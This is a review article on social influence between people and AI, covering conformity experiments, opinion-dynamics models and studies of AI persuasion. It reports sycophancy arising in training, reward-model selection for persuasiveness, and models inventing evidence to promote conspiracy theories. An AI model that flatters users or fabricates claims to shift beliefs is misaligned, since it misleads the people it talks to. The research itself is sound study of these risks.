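# Social influence between people and AI systems: how it works and how it is modelled

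## What social influence is, and the basic models of it

Social influence is any change that one party causes in another's opinions, judgements or behaviour. Social psychologists have studied it between people for most of a century, and mathematicians and physicists have modelled how it changes opinions within a group. Until recently the party causing the change was nearly always a person, but now it is often a chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people converse with general-purpose chatbots each week, some of them about politics. People also influence chatbots, whose answers change depending on what the user has told them.

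### Persuasion, conformity and compliance

Persuasion is deliberate influence through messages that the listener is free to reject. Conformity is moving towards the view of another person or a group without being asked to, and it can happen without anyone intending to influence the person who conforms. Compliance is doing what someone has requested, with or without a change of mind. For example, a guest who takes off their shoes at the host's request has complied even if they disagree with the rule.

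*People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment by the psychologist Paolo Riva and colleagues that isolates conformity quite well. Participants looked at an image of between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds and guessed how many there were. They then saw two other estimates, one labelled as an AI's and one as a human's, and guessed again. One of these estimates was about 15% too high and the other about 15% too low. Since nobody argued for either estimate, any movement towards one of them came from seeing it and its label.

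*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for changing a judgment in response to another party, and gave them their standard names. Informational influence is accepting what another party says as evidence about reality, because they may know better. Normative influence is going along with what others expect, because meeting their expectations feels better than disappointing them.

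To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard modified a task by Solomon Asch in which a student has to say which of three lines matches a given one. The right answer is easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants, who are confederates of the experimenter, all announce the same wrong answer. Each student went through the 18 trials twice, and so had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer. Students did so 7.08 times on average when they sat face to face with three confederates, and 5.92 times when they sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. In another version, the partitioned students were told that they were a group competing with other groups for theatre tickets. They went along with the wrong answer 12.47 times on average, although each error could only hurt the group's chances. The lines and the false answers were the same in every version, so the additional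 errors are hard to attribute to information.

The 5.92 errors made behind the partitions do not measure informational influence alone because, as Deutsch and Gerard acknowledge, many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. The experiment also showed that people who have committed to a first opinion are harder to influence, which matters for the models below. When students wrote down their own answer before hearing the others, face-to-face errors fell from 7.08 to below 3.

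*Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open psychology textbook, links informational influence to private acceptance, in which the person actually adopts the new opinion. Someone who goes along only to fit in may drop the opinion once they leave the group. It is easy to see why a user might credit a machine with knowledge, but much less obvious why they would care about its approval.

### What a chatbot is, and how training can make it agreeable

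A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a huge body of text to produce language, one word or word fragment at a time. Today's chatbots are LLMs with further training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of arbitrary text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated pairs of an instruction and a good response. In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the LLM to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer those that side with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly and the LLM will agree more often. Researchers call the result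 sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with or validate what the user says, whether or not it is true.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each one, generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting for high reward made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, so approval favoured the truth on most questions of this type.

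Preference training also explains only part of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main part. Yang and colleagues tested three open models after every stage of training and found that preference training raised the sycophancy score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present before that stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the behaviour. Every model deferred to claims that the user put into the question as soon as pre-training ended. Dropping an answer because the user objected to it was largely absent at that point and appeared only with later training. This second finding seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models abandoned correct answers more often after pre-training alone than after all their training.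 The most likely explanation is that the tests differed. Yao and colleagues used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations.

### Measuring a change of mind

Experiments on persuasion mostly follow one design. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each persuadee (the person whose view the researchers measure) rated their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, after which they rated their agreement again. Other participants had a control conversation with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.

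The control conversation is there because ratings drift. People rarely give exactly the same number twice, and some may guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment spreads such tendencies evenly across the groups, apart from chance, so subtraction removes what the groups have in common. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) defines the effect accordingly:

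$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a group's mean rating after the conversation. (Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.) The result is in percentage points. It is an average: an effect of 5 points could mean that everybody moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the others stayed where they were.

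Many studies instead report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results from different scales roughly comparable. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one effect in several units. In one arm of the experiment, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the participant's view on universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This was 0.49 points on the study's five-point scale, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When answers to one survey item were counted only as support or non-support, the shift was 21 percentage points, because a modest change in attitude moves many people from neutral to in favour. All four figures describe the effect of the same conversation, and a "percentage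 point" on a rating scale is not the same as a percentage point of voters.

Conformity experiments need a measure relative to the opinion on display. The simplest is the weight on advice, the share of the distance between one's first estimate and the advice that one moves after hearing it. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, who showed participants the same four opinions under either human names or the names of AI services, used a variant:

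$$\text{conformity} = \frac{|\text{Pre} - M| - |\text{Post} - M|}{|\text{Pre} - M| + |\text{Post} - M|}$$

Here Pre and Post are the person's judgements before and after, and $M$ is the mean of the opinions they saw. Someone who moves from 4 to 6 when $M$ is 7.5 scores $(3.5 - 1.5)/(3.5 + 1.5) = 0.4$, while their weight on advice is $2/3.5$, or 0.57. Both measures are 0 for no movement and 1 for full adoption, but they differ in between, so a score from one study should not be compared with a weight on advice from another.

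### Models that average

The weight on advice is already a small model of influence. If a person gives weight $w$ to advice $a$, their opinion goes from $x$ to $(1-w)x + wa$. Let everyone do this to everyone else, over and over, and the outcome is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot set out in 1974. It treats an opinion as a number, say from 0 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement:

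$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

In this formula, $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of party $i$ at round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to the opinion of party $j$. The weights are never negative, and each party's weights add up to 1. A party can also give weight to its own opinion ($w_{ii}$), so the model can represent a person who considers others' opinions without fully adopting them.

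Under fairly mild conditions, everybody ends up with the same opinion. According to *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020), the group reaches consensus if and only if the matrix of weights $W$, raised to some power, has a column with no zeros. This means that after some number of rounds, everybody's opinion must depend at least partly on the same party's starting opinion. Two people who put all their weight on each other don't meet this condition. If they start at 0.2 and 0.8, they swap opinions in every round and never settle.

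Universal agreement is not what most arguments produce, though. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, from 1990, repairs this by adding a constant pull back to where each party began:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + \theta_i\, x_i(0)$$

The new symbols are $x_i(0)$, the starting opinion of party $i$, and $\theta_i$, its stubbornness, a number from 0 to 1. A party with $\theta_i = 0$ follows the DeGroot rule, and one with $\theta_i = 1$ never changes its opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes a party between these extremes as "anchored" at its initial opinion, which it factors into every step. Some papers instead use susceptibility, which is $1-\theta_i$, so the same number can have opposite meanings in different papers. The students who wrote down their answer before hearing the confederates behaved like people with a higher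 $\theta$.

Opinions in this model settle if every party is either somewhat stubborn or connected to somebody who is, according to *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs* (2024). Where they settle can be worked out without running the rounds. The formula, as in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), is

$$x(\infty) = \big(I - (I-\Theta)W\big)^{-1}\,\Theta\, x(0)$$

where $x(0)$ and $x(\infty)$ list everyone's starting and final opinions, $\Theta$ is a table with the stubbornness values down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

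Suppose two people start with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. Each has stubbornness 0.5 and puts the remaining weight on the other person's opinion. In the first round, the lower opinion moves to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the higher one also moves to 0.5. They don't stay there, because each person still gives weight to their own starting opinion. Their opinions move back and forth before settling at 0.4 and 0.6, where each is two thirds the person's own starting opinion and one third the other's. We call this case the reciprocal partner.

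If the second person is replaced by a partner that always holds 0.8 ($\theta = 1$), the first person moves to 0.5 and stays there. The first person is unchanged but moves 0.3 instead of 0.2, because the partner no longer moves toward them. If the partner instead repeats whatever the first person currently thinks, the first person stays at 0.2, because they never hear a different opinion.

| Partner | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Settles at |
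|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.4 |
| Immovable | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Echoing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

(The table tracks the first person's opinion.) In a variant of the echo, the partner opens with 0.8 and then repeats what the person said in the round before. The person jumps to 0.5 at first but drifts back to 0.2 over the following rounds, so a partner with no stubbornness has no lasting influence, whatever opinion it starts with.

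One objection to this is that people don't average in views they find absurd. Bounded-confidence models account for this by having each party average only the opinions within some distance $\varepsilon$ of its own. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the two people above, who are 0.6 apart, would never influence each other.

Experiments support averaging and stubbornness more than the confidence bound. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people most often kept their opinion, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other party's. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two, and hardly at all on the distance between their opinions. Another experiment found that people converged more with peers they felt close to, which fits the bound better. The backfire effect, in which people move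 away from a message, has been hard to reproduce. When researchers looked for it by showing people distant opinions, people more often moved towards the source.

A weight $w_{ij}$ is also the same whether party $i$ moves toward $j$ because it thinks $j$ knows better or just because it wants to avoid conflict.

### Bayes' rule

The other main family of models starts from the informational side only. It treats the person as weighing evidence about whether some hypothesis is true, and asks how far their belief ought to move. The answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

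$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

$H$ is the hypothesis, $\neg H$ its negation and $E$ the new evidence. The last fraction is the odds on $H$ before the evidence, so a belief of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

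Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this rule in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. Sixty participants played a physician choosing between two diseases that were initially equally likely. They saw a symptom that pointed to the right disease two times in three, and up to three diagnoses from human or AI clinicians who were also right two times in three. The symptom and each diagnosis therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2. A symptom of appendicitis makes the odds of appendicitis 2 to 1. A clinician who agrees doubles them to 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%), and one who disagrees halves them.

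Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and then each source can have its own weight:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(S)} = \beta_{\text{bias}} + \beta_{\text{PI}}\,L_{\text{PI}} + \beta_{\text{H}}\,L_{\text{H}} + \beta_{\text{AI}}\,L_{\text{AI}}$$

$P(A)$ and $P(S)$ are the person's final probabilities for the two diseases. Each $L$ is the summed log likelihood ratio from one type of source: private information (the symptom), human clinicians or AI clinicians. $\beta_{\text{bias}}$ is any initial leaning. A weight $\beta$ of 1 means the person uses the source exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The estimated weights were 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advice and 0.87 for AI advice, so an AI diagnosis multiplied the odds by about 1.8 when it should have doubled them.

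Because humans and AI had the same stated accuracy, Zhong and colleagues interpret the gap between 1.00 and 0.87 as normative influence. That reading is generous, because nobody was watching the participants or expecting anything of them, and the "clinicians" were abstract icons. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have believed the AI was as accurate as the instructions said. The gap also disappeared in a second study, where accuracy differed between sources. The method does show how to express the influence of a person, a machine and one's own perception in the same unit.

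Bayes' rule and averaging give different results when a partner merely echoes a person's opinion. An average lies between the opinions that go into it, so in the averaging models an echo can only keep the person's opinion where it is. Under Bayes' rule, the effect depends on how the person interprets the echo. Agreement from a partner that would agree either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who knows this does not change their belief. But if a person who gives a claim a probability of 0.2 mistakes the echo for an independent adviser who is right two times in three, each "yes, I doubt it too" halves the odds. After two such replies, the probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11 to 0.06, even though the partner has provided no new information.

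### Which partner an AI system resembles

In most persuasion experiments, the AI doesn't change its stance because researchers tell it which one to argue for. They record only what happens to the human it is trying to persuade. Researchers also assign stances to the human persuaders, so the comparison between human and AI persuaders is fair, but it doesn't show how either would behave in a conversation where both sides are free to change their minds.

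Without such instructions, sycophancy makes a chatbot look more like an echo, but no single value of stubbornness describes all of its behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that even models fresh from pre-training gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable source, as a party with sensible weights $w_{ij}$ would. Yet when a user objected and named another answer, most of the fully trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

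There may also be a pull that none of the three partners has. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, let groups of LLMs debate contested topics, gave each a starting opinion in its prompt, and fitted DeGroot, Friedkin-Johnsen and related models to the way their stances moved. The fit improved greatly, with errors up to 88% smaller, once they added a term that draws every party towards a fixed opinion $b$:

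$$x(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}}\, W x(t) + \lambda_0\, x(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

The three $\lambda$ are weights on the others' opinions, the starting opinions and $b$, and they add up to 1. The value of $b$ depends on the model and the topic, and it plausibly comes from training. These conversations were between machines, so the strength of the pull toward $b$ when one party is a person is not yet known. In the two-party example, the pull would matter a good deal. If the partner starts at 0.8 but gives that opinion no weight, and splits its weight equally between the person's opinion and a built-in opinion of 0.3, then the person, who started at 0.2, ends at about 0.23.

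## How AI arguments change minds, compared with human ones

The averaging model treats an AI persuader with an assigned stance as a partner whose opinion never changes, and assumes that people give that partner a fixed weight. The weight could be high because people think the machine is knowledgeable, or because it gives them more reasons to change their mind. The largest comparison of AI and human persuaders separates these explanations reasonably well because participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human, although a 300-word reply within a second would strongly suggest an AI.

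### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The first three concerned ten UK policy stances, with human persuaders online for live matching. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to persuade by providing information. Their human competitors came in five classes:

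- Random laypeople (132), recruited online.
- Selected laypeople (87), the winners of a separate four-round persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters (56) of world championship standard. Each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, though without learning how persuasive they had been.
- Coached elite debaters (43), who also had a training tool.
- Professional canvassers (19) from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and got the issues a week in advance.

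The experts could earn cash bonuses of £1,000, but AI was still more persuasive than every class of human persuader. In the first two studies, it moved attitudes by 13.9 points on average, 6.0 points more than the elite debaters did. In the third study, the canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more. No individual human did better than the AI either. Persuaders within a class differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even someone far above their class average would have moved attitudes by only a point or two more than that average.

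Human persuaders who relied more on rapport than on facts were no more persuasive than those who led with facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. The AI's lead over these persuaders was again 6.0 points.

Coaching helped somewhat. A coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The AI led coached debaters by 4.1 points, about a third less than its lead over uncoached debaters in the earlier study.

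### Slowing the AI down

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including reading and thinking. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI that had to roughly match the debaters on both.

Delaying a message is easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the requested length every day, so that the average over the whole study would come out right:

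$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length to request on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average length so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the sample already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and the model had averaged 61 by the halfway point, the length to request would be $(51 - 0.5 \times 61)/0.5 = 41$ words.

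| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

When the AI was limited to human message length and speed, its lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is the project's most informative result, because the limited AI was the same kind of system with the same kind of instructions, and participants were randomly assigned to talk to it. The AI should have kept most of any advantage from better reasoning or a more patient tone in short messages, which suggests that its lead came mainly from length and speed.

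The debaters who tied with the constrained AI had been coached. Comparing across the two studies, uncoached debaters were still nearly 2 points behind it, so throughput may not explain all of the original gap. The chat interface also slowed people down. It disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and did not let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster, and so would anyone who could speak instead of typing. It is unknown whether the AI would keep its lead in a spoken or face-to-face conversation.

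### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that speed and length matter because they let the AI make more checkable factual claims. They call this "claim density", although they count claims per conversation, not per word. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

Persuadees noticed a loss of information more than a loss of warmth, as we would expect if the constraint removed claims. On scales from 0 to 100, their ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points, and they rated the partner 7.5 points more human.

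The number of claims should also predict persuasion for both human and AI persuaders. Across 13 conditions, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the fit was about as good within the human conditions alone and within the AI conditions alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. The remaining gap was 0.9 points in one version of the analysis and 1.4 points in the opposite direction in the other. In a model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims predicted persuasion better.

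This is good evidence but weaker than the constraint experiment, because nobody randomised the number of claims on its own. A fit to 13 averages can look excellent when other variables rise with the number of claims. The AI conditions with more claims also had longer and faster messages, which may have left persuadees less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, accounting for 89% of the variation instead of 75%. People were also poor judges of honesty. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Few people can check a statistic about housing policy in the middle of a chat, so a false one persuades about as well as a true one.

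More claims could produce more persuasion in at least three ways, which Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell apart. Each claim may persuade a little. More claims may raise the chance that a person meets the one argument they are receptive to. Or people may barely weigh the claims and instead take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

Going from 12 to 37 claims, about 1.6 doublings, added 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate held throughout, the second dozen claims would add much less than the first. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong and independent claims would each raise the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. An attitude scale is not a probability, but returns that diminish this fast suggest that people treat later claims as partly repeating earlier ones, or stop taking them in.

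### Does the account hold for other models and prompts?

The idea that information drives AI persuasion came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue for 707 political stances with 76,977 people in the UK, and randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. A prompt to provide facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (a style of extended, sympathetic conversation) did worse than that basic prompt. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. This is higher than the 0.17 points per claim implied by the constraint experiment, but conversations in the *Levers* study averaged only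 5.6 claims, and if returns diminish, each extra claim adds more when there are few.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The more persuasive version made over 25 claims per conversation when its prompt asked for information.

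The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the open models' base effect of 7.3. The selected replies contained more claims, although the reward model had not been instructed to favour them, which supports the account. But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim explains about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model evidently selected for something else as well, perhaps which claims were made. Across all conditions, the number of claims likewise explained only part of the variation in persuasiveness, 44% overall and 75% among models with a developer's own training.

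If a long list of claims persuades mainly because it includes the right argument for the listener, personalisation should help a model choose that argument. Some models had the person's initial rating and their reasons for it, and others were also trained on details such as age and party. The gain from personalisation averaged 0.43 points and never exceeded 1 point. Either people differ little in which arguments move them, or the models could not work out the differences from the information they had.

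*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, although the larger study did find one. In that study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. A conversation lets the AI answer objections, but it also has room for more claims, so the difference does not show that interaction itself is persuasive.

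It is harder to change people's minds about election candidates, because voters already know a lot about them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate rose by around 2–3 points out of 100, which is more than the average political advertisement achieves but much less than the effects on policy views. The same method shifted views on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs by over 10 points. A Bayesian would expect this contrast, since new facts should move people most when they know little about a subject. Among 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success, and talking about policy worked better than talking about personality.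 The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose.

### Conspiracy beliefs: which facts, and how many

Conspiracy beliefs are often thought to resist evidence. In a series of experiments that began in 2024, participants describe a conspiracy theory they believe and why they believe it. A model summarises this in one statement, and participants rate their confidence in that statement before and after an AI argues against it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the components of this treatment by changing one at a time.

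The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from a start of about 80. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or instructing the AI to inform rather than persuade. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, in which case belief fell by 3.8 points. The AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy in these conversations, but this did not make up for the missing facts.

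So facts were necessary, but their number seems to have mattered less. A version with short replies halved the length of the conversation and cut the number of claims by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. At the rate of 2.6 points per doubling, this should have reduced the effect by about 1.5 points. Instead, belief fell by 2.7 points more than in the standard version, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more, so the predicted loss is only just inside the interval. A single written message, with no conversation, kept an estimated 79% of the effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

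The two projects' findings can be partly reconciled. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI reads the person's reasons for their belief before it responds, so its first few claims can address those reasons directly. A persuader on housing policy usually does not know the person's reasons and must try many arguments. On this reading, making many claims partly substitutes for knowing which are relevant. The small gain from personalisation counts against this explanation, although only some of the personalised models had the person's stated reasons. Settling the matter would take an experiment that varies the number and relevance of claims separately.

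These ratings are degrees of confidence, so both families of models can express them. In a second study, the standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic. If the AI's position is set at zero, the weight on its advice was 14.6/80.5, or 0.18. In odds, belief fell from about 4.1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. A whole conversation of counterevidence thus had about the same effect as one adviser who is right two times in three. These calculations treat the average as one person, but 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, while others hardly moved. Believers responded to evidence, but far less than if they had taken each claim as reliable and independent.

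### When the AI argues for something false

Arguments against conspiracy theories might work because the facts support them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having AI argue for and against such theories. Their 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, though over a quarter of its claims in the first study were false.

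The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

In another study, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This barely changed how well it reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but its effect when told to promote them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the accuracy instruction. Yet the number of substantive claims per conversation, averaged over both directions, barely changed (12.0, compared with 12.6).

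The number of claims alone cannot explain that drop. People may be unable to tell true claims from false ones, but the most convincing claims for a false theory tend to be false, and a truthful persuader cannot use them. The persuader could still use the truth selectively, for example by presenting suggestive facts without their context, and this also shifted people's beliefs.

However, models that lied more did not reliably persuade more. The fourth study gave newer models permission to invent evidence. When promoting a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and raised belief by 16 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead of promoting it as instructed, which lowered belief by 14 points.

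The study of 19 models also found that whatever made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when its prompt asked for information. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones and start to use weaker material. The false claims would then be a side effect of making more claims. The researchers' own test provides limited support for this explanation. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, but it also raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 points.

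### Why earlier comparisons found no difference

As recently as 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was $g = 0.02$ standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But chance did not explain about three quarters of the variation between the results, so the average combined different situations.

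Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single finished message, often of fewer than 200 words, and five used models from the GPT-3 generation. In a single-message comparison, the human author can take as long as they like and readers see texts of similar length, so nearly everything that gave AI its lead in 2026 is absent. If throughput is AI's main advantage, AI and human messages should be about equally persuasive under these conditions.

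The other five comparisons used live exchanges, as the later contests did. In one study, GPT-4 debated people on political topics, with or without personal information about them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and humans with a financial incentive could steer people's answers in a quiz. Later work on that experiment attributed part of the AI's advantage to emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this effect in their own data. Their AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and its lead remained after they adjusted for word use.

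Conversation alone did not guarantee an advantage. Hölbling and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used format, topic and type of AI as predictors. For a Claude 3 model in a live political conversation, the coefficients add up to $0.442 - 0.221 - 0.236 = -0.015$, which is no advantage. Two of the largest comparisons used this combination. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the statistical model may well overfit, because it has six coefficients and only 12 results. The later experiments used newer AI models that produce more claims, instructed them to rely on information, and compared them with people who had to compose every reply on the spot. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

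### From opinions to actions

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6.

Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give (by 6.0 percentage points), and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

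This result extends the AI's lead to behaviour, but it provides little evidence about claim density. The researchers prompted the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because earlier research had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The people they tried to persuade rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers had listed in advance, with the largest difference in forming a concrete plan to give. These consistently higher ratings may just mean that people think well of whoever convinced them. The stakes were also small, since giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing a vote.

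People's opinions can change without a matching change in their actions. In the fourth study on conspiracy theories, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation with the AI, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, private belief shifted about as much with most models, but willingness to post in its favour rose by at most 9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims that might embarrass them. If so, normative influence did play a part, but it came from an imagined audience rather than the AI.

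### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect of one conversation disappears within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their persuadees to rate the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When donors received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the donors gave.

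The effect that remained after ten months is small, but it helps interpret the other results. People who had only tried to please the researchers, or had clicked without thinking, would have no reason to still show it.

More of the AI's effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for the election experiment. After a median of ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained.

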